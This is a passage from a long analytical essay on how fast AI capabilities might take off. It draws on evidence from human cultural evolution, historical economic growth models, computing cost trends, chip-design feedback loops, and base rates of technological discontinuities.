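To recreate that situation, an AI developer would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, slightly alter the design and start again. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run. They usually train each new flagship model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the one before. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only 11% as much as the latest, so reusing their training would bring little benefit. On this account, as in Christiano's argument about selection pressures, the human leap came from something evolution had neglected.

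Pope's figure of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with the stone tools. If hominins broke through the bottleneck 600,000 years ago, technology should have started to advance quickly soon afterwards. Instead, the number of steps needed to make the most complex stone tools rose from seven to 18 over hundreds of thousands of years. Either people became better at passing on knowledge very gradually, or something else, such as small and scattered populations, was also holding them back.

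Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible in other ways. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or gather their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than any before it.

### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that animals already had ways around the bottleneck. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex. Kulveit asks why animals that could already learn from each other in these ways didn't pass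 on more, if doing so would have been so valuable.

Mirror neurons are weak evidence that animals could have passed on much more. Chimpanzees are poor at learning from demonstrations, as the comparison with German children showed, so recognising an action evidently doesn't guarantee being able to copy a technique. The early tools are more relevant. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking.

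This would support Kulveit if hominins with fairly small brains were already preserving what they learned, but they may have reinvented simple tools repeatedly. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that the evidence for copied technique in Oldowan and early Acheulean tools is weak, and that the makers could probably have invented the designs themselves.

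Kulveit suggests that culture may have mattered because it was a new kind of evolutionary search, one that ran across many brains at once and faster than genetic evolution. That search could find things such as fire, symbolic communication and trade, and people would then have benefited from learning more. He imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises a person's fitness by 50%. Its inhabitants could have had enough memory and copying ability to use the string for ages before anyone found it, and everything would then change abruptly.

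A commenter replied that animals' ways of passing on learning can't carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that symbolic language is the sort of invention that might appear suddenly. Calvin's comparison of calls and speech in Scientific American makes this plausible. Wild chimpanzees use about three dozen calls, each with its own meaning. English speakers use about three dozen speech sounds, which mean nothing by themselves but can form more than 46,000 sequences of three. Most of these would make poor words, but a new rule for using the same number of sounds could still have greatly increased what people could express.

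Another commenter considers farming a better candidate for the leap than the origin of our species, since farming began independently in six places. The populations in those places had been separated for thousands of years, so no single mutation just before farming could have spread to all of them. They may have reached a similar threshold in knowledge or population, or responded to the same change in climate.

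Kulveit also doubts that AI training is free of the bottleneck. If someone explains something new to GPT-4, the model can't use it in a new conversation. A company can train later models on what users and AI systems worked out, but whatever it doesn't collect is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If AI systems began to keep and share these lessons reliably, their abilities might improve abruptly even if the models stayed the same size.

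Pope claims that we can infer nothing from evolution about how fast AI will progress, once we understand why humans leapt ahead and see that the cause is absent from AI development. Kulveit is right that we don't understand the cause well enough to say this. But not understanding it doesn't make a leap in AI likely, and Kulveit himself is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution.

### If intelligence explosions are social

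In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new form of social organisation. Primate intelligence rose with group size, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy built that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents, and they think the usual picture of one mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

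The long delay before farming supports their emphasis on society, but they go too far in saying that none of these explosions was an upgrade to individual minds. The second burst of brain growth overlapped with the period when tools became much more complex. Group size is also hard to use as evidence for extinct species because, as Ben-Dor and Barkai point out, researchers estimate it from the size of the brain's cortex.

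Even if the next explosion is social, it could be fast. Evans and colleagues give no speeds, but they describe AI agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. Raising and teaching a person takes years, while making a nearly exact copy of an agent takes far less time. In the third row of the copying example, knowledge doubles about every 71 rounds of learning. That would take about 1,800 years for people with 25-year generations and ten weeks for agents that complete a round each day.

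Agents might not manage that pace, because somebody or something still has to discover techniques worth copying, and many discoveries depend on slow experiments. A social explosion could also happen inside one company. Hanson expected it to involve the whole of society, because he argued that progress needs insights from a large community, but a company could run a very large community of AI agents in its own data centres and keep their discoveries to itself.

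## The Industrial Revolution and long-run economic growth

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, is a broader measure of human power than the number of steps needed to make a stone tool, and economists can estimate it for the period since farming began. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC who each lived on about $400 a year in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. By 2019 output was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. The first nine doublings took almost 12,000 years, and the next six and a half took 200.

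Economic growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution, when Britain and then other countries began to replace muscle power and handwork with machines, many of them driven by coal. Growth is now far faster than it was before 1700, but researchers disagree about whether it jumped from one steady rate to another or had been speeding up all along. If it jumped, it could jump again with little warning, whereas a smooth acceleration should be visible years ahead.

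### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson takes the first view. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. The table shows his preferred version of the model.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
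| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He thought the world was still in a long transition, and that the industrial part of the economy would not outweigh the older part until 2020. In a simpler version of the model, which adds four exponentials, industry doubles every 15 years.

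World growth can accelerate even if each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. This would happen if, for example, an old economy of 1,000 units doubled every 900 years and a new sector of one unit doubled every 15 years.

| Years passed | Old economy | New sector | Annual growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 75 | 1,059 | 32 | 0.2% |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 2.3% |
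| 225 | 1,189 | 32,768 | 4.6% |

Total growth rises almost thirtyfold in the first 150 years, simply because the fast sector becomes a larger share of the whole.

Hanson found that farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over more gradually, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, for example, and farmers adopted industrial technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. Each took much less time than the old economy had needed to double. He thinks the Industrial Revolution deserves to be called a "singularity".

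Hanson then supposes that the next change will resemble the shifts to farming and industry. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. Similar speed-ups would reduce today's doubling time of 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which fits his six-year doubling time better. He gets 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the 1998 paper and mentions days in the abstract of another version.

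The timing is much less certain. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and has already doubled about ten times under industry, so by that comparison a new mode is overdue. Hanson also considers an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the next change would come around 2075. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to start doubling at least once a month within about a century, after a transition of five years or less. Five years is about a third of the present doubling time, and the Industrial Revolution likewise took about a third of the doubling time under farming.

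These forecasts are far too precise for a pattern based on two or three changes. Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. For recent years, the preferred version overestimates growth. It implies about 5.5% a year around 2020, but output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

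### One accelerating curve

The rival view began with population, which is a reasonable stand-in for output before 1800 because most people lived barely above subsistence. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling therefore takes about half the remaining time. The table compares the formula with other estimates, which up to 1990 come from Kremer's work, described below.

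| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 680 million | 720 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, when there were about 8.3 billion people. The exact day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. But it predicted population well for longer than its reputation suggests. In 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and the 2026 date, the population was still above the predicted level, as Willms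 notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*.

Von Foerster and his co-authors expected population growth to speed up because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. Most other animals compete for food as they become more numerous, which slows their growth.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into an economic model. Any number of people can use the same idea for a better plough, so the cost of inventing it doesn't depend on how many people benefit. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. In Kremer's model, technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to population.

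He then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology then leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. If a world population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, it will grow by 0.1% a year when it reaches 200 million. In the growth equation from the first section, this corresponds to an exponent of 2.

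Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population, as his model predicts. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world growth curve, but there are few such societies and they differed in other ways.

Roodman applied similar reasoning to output. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every unit of output adds one unit to each input that can grow. If only labour, capital and skills grow, output doubles in each generation. If technology also grows, it multiplies what the other inputs produce, so when all four inputs rise from 1 to 2, output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. The economy can then add four units to each input, which brings them to 6 and output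 to 36. In the next generation output reaches 1,764.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds that growth can explode in this way even when new ideas become harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more on looking for them.

To fit this idea to history, he built a model in which wars, plagues and lucky inventions randomly speed up or slow down growth, and each shock affects all later growth. In one of 20 simulated histories, output became infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000. The model's estimated exponent is 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

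Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The range doesn't allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

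### Did the Industrial Revolution break the trend?

Roodman also used his model to test whether the Industrial Revolution continued the earlier pattern of growth. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, any given three results in a row would all be above the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

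AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a very crude analysis that plots output against its doubling time on logarithmic scales and finds the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend. The paper does not take a considered view on the question.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A century of unusually fast growth looks small on a scale of thousands of years, and both the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as ripples on Roodman's long-run graph. The Industrial Revolution was probably faster than earlier growth would have suggested, but still roughly fits an accelerating curve. This would explain why it was missing from AI Impacts' list of periods when output doubled more than four times as fast as ever before.

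### How much the early data can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. The economist Brad DeLong, whose output estimates Hanson used, similarly warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that different estimates may roughly agree and still be wrong.

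The long-run trend is very sensitive to such errors. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed instead of accelerating. Even if Kremer's figures are correct, growth was far from smooth. Population grew by 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC but by only 0.04% in the first thousand years AD, even though there were more people to have ideas.

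Replying to Garfinkel, Christiano accepted that the early figures might be useless for this purpose. But he argued that this leaves continuous acceleration as the simpler explanation, since growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better. In Hanson's comparison, his own model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so his should fit better even if it is wrong.

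Christiano's point about simplicity is fair, but growth after 1500 can't decide between the two views. A single change of mode spread over several centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it was happening, as in the example of the old economy and the new sector. Garfinkel's finding is also limited, because he tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to output, which is a stronger claim than Roodman's. If the growth rate rises more slowly than output, output still reaches infinity if nothing interrupts it. The data before 1500 are probably too poor to rule out either view.

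### The slowdown since the 1960s

Modern data are much better, and they show that the acceleration stopped. On Kremer's estimates, world population took about 590 years to double from its AD 1000 level. The next three doublings took about 240, 110 and 40 years, the last ending around 1977. The next doubling is still incomplete after almost 50 years. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

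Growth in output has slowed as well. *Hyperbolic growth* points out that, apart from rare fluctuations, the economy had always grown faster after three doublings than before them. Yet world output has doubled about four times since 1955, and annual growth has fallen from almost 6% to about 3.5%. The essay suggests that the period of fastest growth may already be over. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth has fallen far behind the long-run trend over the last half-century. In Roodman's tests, every result since 1990 was unusually low.

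Growth in the richest countries, where firms can't catch up by copying others, hasn't accelerated either. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the world economy and its capacity for research have become much larger. This is hard to explain with theories in which a bigger economy always innovates faster.

One possible reason for the slowdown is that the loop between people and ideas in Kremer's model weakened. In the twentieth century richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the same rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains how AI could restore the loop. If machines can do most human work, a larger economy can build more of them, and those machines can increase output further. The slowdown is therefore strong evidence that growth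 does not accelerate automatically, but weaker evidence about how an economy whose workers are machines would grow.

### How suddenly growth could accelerate again

On a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent, each doubling of world output takes 68% as long as the one before. A four-year doubling would start about 13 years before the date when output becomes infinite, and a one-year doubling about three years before it. If that date is 2047, the four-year doubling would begin in 2034. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output would already be growing by about 9% a year, roughly three times the actual rate.

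Hanson's growth modes would bring a more sudden change. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution in relative terms, he calculates that output would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. That would leave hardly any time for a four-year doubling first. Within another two years, output might have grown a millionfold. A transition as sharp in relative terms as the arrival of farming would be faster still. But farming took millennia to spread, and the estimate of a few years depends on the assumption that each transition shortens in proportion to the economy's doubling time.

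Garfinkel thinks it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off. If it was, past growth shows that growth can change greatly, but we can't use it to predict when another acceleration would happen. We would have to judge the speed of the next change from its cause.

Even a jump in world growth might give some warning to people who watched the right part of the economy. In Hanson's model, a new mode of growth expands quickly for a long time before it is large enough to affect total growth. The number of scientific journals, for instance, had been doubling about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Christiano describes a similar path for AI. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and ten points a year or two later.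 He thinks this would probably still be too gradual to count as a fast takeoff.

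## Computer chips, software and jumps in other technologies

Computing is one part of the economy where growth did change pace abruptly, and good records show when. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to 2006 computers. He measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. By 2006, computing cost about one seven-trillionth as much as the same work done by hand.

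### The falling cost of computing

Almost all of that fall came after 1944. The table shows how long the cost of computing took to halve. The first three rows use Nordhaus's growth rates. The others use rates from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which covers processors, the chips that do the calculating, instead of whole computers.

| Period | Device | Time for the cost to halve |
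|---|---|---|
| Before 1944 | Calculating machines | about 23 years |
| 1945–1980 | Computers | 1.9 years |
| 1980–2006 | Computers | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | Ordinary processors | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | about 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics chips | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics chips | 3.7 years |

Computing speed jumped as engineers replaced mechanical parts with electrical relays and then vacuum tubes. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was 18 times as fast as a person, and the typical machine of the 1940s was 1,670 times as fast. At the earlier pace of about 3% a year, that gain would have taken 150 years. The cost of a unit of computing also began to fall faster, but it fell only by a factor of 3.6 between the two periods because the new machines were very expensive.

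The best-known description of later progress is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a given area of chip had doubled every year. The usual version today is a doubling every two years. Nordhaus points out that computing had been getting cheaper very quickly for two decades before Moore's observation. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, the cost of computing took over three years to halve, but in the next decade it took about 11 months. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period.

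Until about 2004, smaller transistors used less power, so a chip could hold twice as many without getting hotter. When this stopped, manufacturers could no longer keep raising the speed of a single processor, so they put several on each chip. Coyle and Hampton find that costs fell more slowly after 2005 and more slowly still after 2015. The figure of 21 years is an average over four benchmarks, including one on which the cost of computing rose. Without that benchmark, the average would be about eight years. Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and which developers use to train AI, kept getting cheaper much faster.

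### Faster computers that help to design faster computers

Throughout this period, engineers used each generation of computers to design the next. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a superhuman intelligence that already improves itself. Faster chips let Intel run better simulations and give more of the design work to software, which helps it make faster chips. Yet Intel did not leave the rest of the world behind, and its growth slowed as it got larger. Naam concludes that other forces tend to limit such feedback loops. Hanson had argued more generally in 2008 that several things can each encourage the next in a circle without making growth accelerate.

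Yudkowsky answers that the engineers' brains stayed the same. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he compares the chip industry to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays him $500 a year. His cumulative earnings now grow by $100,500 a year, which is still linear growth. They would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting a share of everything he earned.

Yudkowsky suggests testing the strength of a feedback loop by adding a windfall and checking how much it speeds up the growth that follows. He guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, and 17 months if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future.

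A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He had never worked at Intel, and his numbers are guesses. By 2013 he accepted that engineers needed computers to design a processor with two billion transistors, but this doesn't show that doubling the computers' speed would make progress much faster.

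The loop would be far stronger if the engineers ran on the chips. Yudkowsky imagines simulated engineers whose thinking speeds up as chips do, so each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before, as in Solomonoff's toy model. If the simulation had begun in 2008 and chip speed doubled every 18 months of the engineers' own time, eight doublings would have made them 256 times as fast after 12 of their years. If progress then stopped for ten years of their time, only two weeks would pass for the rest of the world.

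Yudkowsky doesn't consider this scenario realistic, and it works only if the engineers' robots and factories speed up too. But it shows why Intel's steady growth is weak evidence about a loop in which the researchers also improve.

### How much harder each doubling became

A loop accelerates only if researchers improve faster than their problems get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much harder chips became to improve. They divided the research spending of 41 chip firms and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, therefore halved about every ten years.

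The figure depends on which spending counts as research on chip density. Bloom and colleagues found increases of 8-fold to 26-fold with other reasonable choices, and about 350-fold for Intel alone.

The research effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 14% with each doubling. Companies kept up by spending more on human researchers. If a chip with twice the density ran Yudkowsky's simulated engineers twice as fast, their speed would rise by much more than the 14% needed to keep pace, and each doubling would take only 57% as long as the last. In the growth equation from the first section, the exponent would be about 1.8, and growth would be hyperbolic. With a fixed number of researchers working at a fixed speed, the exponent would be about 0.8, and the percentage growth rate would fall.

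On these figures, the finding by Bloom and colleagues is compatible with an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. For the loop merely to keep its old pace, chips would have to get harder to improve as fast as the engineers got better. Yudkowsky recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested something like this to him in 2001. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence, and the historical 14% is no reason to expect one either.

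The calculation's main weakness is that it treats research as nothing but thinking. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes time to build. Vinding likewise expects hardware production and energy to become bottlenecks soon, even with a million times as many agents working on better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates chip design, chip production and AI software into three feedback loops. Only the software loop could avoid the wait for new factories.

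### Progress in software

Better software lets a computer do more without any change to its chips. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the gains from better algorithms, the procedures that programs follow, with the gains from better hardware. As the announcement of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* lists them, her fields were:

- programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together
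- chess and Go
- physics simulation
- factoring large numbers
- mixed integer programming, which finds the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers
- some forms of machine learning

Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Most improvements were small, and together they formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

For some individual problems, software contributed far more than hardware. Hanson's *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* quotes a case in which a calculation became 43 million times as fast. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. In simulations of many bodies attracting one another, hardware contributed a factor of ten million over 30 years and software a factor of ten billion.

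AI Impacts summarises Grace's evidence on machine learning as showing steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy over several decades, but adds that progress sped up after she collected her data. The fields she studied therefore give little support to the idea that a single insight will suddenly multiply what computers can do, although machine learning, the field closest to modern AI, soon departed from its earlier trend.

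### When exponential hardware buys linear gains

A program can become much faster without becoming much more capable. Thorstad relies on a study by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only about linearly.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he expects most readers to find implausible. If intelligence does grow more slowly than hardware, hardware must grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

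A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows how returns like these could keep a feedback loop from exploding. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a long time T it is roughly proportional to T × log T. Between times 100 and 1,000 it rises only about 15-fold, so the system keeps improving itself but grows only slightly faster than linear growth. The post describes diminishing returns of this kind as very plausible in machine design, but doesn't claim to know.

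Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A fixed difference in chess ratings corresponds to fixed odds of winning. Ignoring draws, a player 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, and a player 800 points ahead has odds of a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Weather forecasts are similar. Small errors in the starting measurements multiply from day to day, so each extra day of useful forecasting needs measurements that are more accurate by some constant factor.

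Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The odds of winning at chess might qualify, but anyone can make a rising series look exponential by changing its scale. As with the test scores of monkeys and apes, we need units that mean something outside the test. For a takeoff, the relevant quantity is how much a system speeds up improvements to its successor, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

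Chip-making is a closer comparison for AI systems doing AI research, because chips are used in further research. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's investment and the computing power it bought both grew exponentially, and that the computing power doubled more quickly. Thorstad's examples are good evidence against expecting intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI research would go if AI systems did it.

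### How often technologies jump

Chips and algorithms mostly improved without large jumps, but other technologies have made them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend an advance arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year jump.

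*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years. In many cases the earlier trend was so unclear that the jump might not be real. The researchers therefore called a jump robust only if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events caused a robust jump of more than a century, and the paper describes each of them.

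| Event | What it improved | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser (2650 BC) | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
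| Paris Gun (1918) | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (for weapons) |
| George Washington Bridge (1931) | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
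| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987) | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the 1,600 miles required until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, because a ballistic missile can't cross an ocean unless it travels extremely fast.

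Nuclear weapons also depended on a threshold, the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent $23 billion in 2018 prices to develop them. Earlier explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice that of TNT over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight.

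Some of the other jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds. The Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted one. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

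The size of a jump also depends on which curve represents the earlier trend. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warships also fit a hyperbola that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Shipbuilders took some forty years to build a larger one.

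The study covered two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. The image-recognition result deserves little weight, because the researchers had only two years of earlier data to compare it with.

### From a list of jumps to a base rate

About a third of the trends, 12 of the 38, contained a robust jump of more than a century. The researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to be discontinuous, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for technologies in general. On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, though this average includes long early periods with poor data.

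The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% in the other study.

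Sempere's sample is fairer, but he mostly judged each technology after reading its Wikipedia article, and the one-third was a guess. Eight of his technologies also appeared in AI Impacts' investigation, which had found large, robust jumps in three of them. A commenter added that a broad field such as robotics contains many separate technologies, so it has more chances to produce a jump. This could make the base rate for AI higher than the rate for a single invention. Sempere put the chance of a jump in AI at about 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been one, but he said he had not reached this number in a principled way.

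Another commenter thought that the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was almost useless for judging the risks of AI. Researchers who search enough records can nearly always find some quantity that rose smoothly, but most people affected by a technology never see that quantity. The Aztecs, for example, encountered large European ships suddenly, even though shipbuilders may have increased the size of their ships gradually.

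## Chess, Go and how fast machines cross the human range

Board games give a clearer record of machines overtaking people than most technologies do, because programs and people have played each other for decades and their results can be measured on the same scale. These results are also relevant to a claim by Yudkowsky that, if true, would make a hard takeoff likely even if AI improved at a steady pace.

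In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky describes two drawings of intelligence. The first is a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how the scale looks in everyday life. The second is a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. An AI that moved along the longer line at a constant speed would pass from the dullest person to the cleverest very quickly, so people would see it go from nearly useless to superhuman with hardly a stage in between.

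*Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* supports the claim with dates from evolution. The first rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve into chimpanzees, and chimpanzees took only about five million to evolve into humans. On this view, it would be absurd to expect AI to take 15 years to get from rat to chimpanzee and then 50 to get from the average human to Einstein. However, as with the hominin fossils, a step that evolution made quickly may still take engineers a long time.

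Nobody has a scale of general intelligence that covers mice, people and machines, so researchers test the claim one task at a time. They count the years between the first program that matches a human beginner and the first that surpasses the best human. The count depends on both the width of the human range and how hard people worked on the problem. It can't be used to place mice at the left end of Yudkowsky's line, because mice can't be tested on games like chess.

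### Elo ratings

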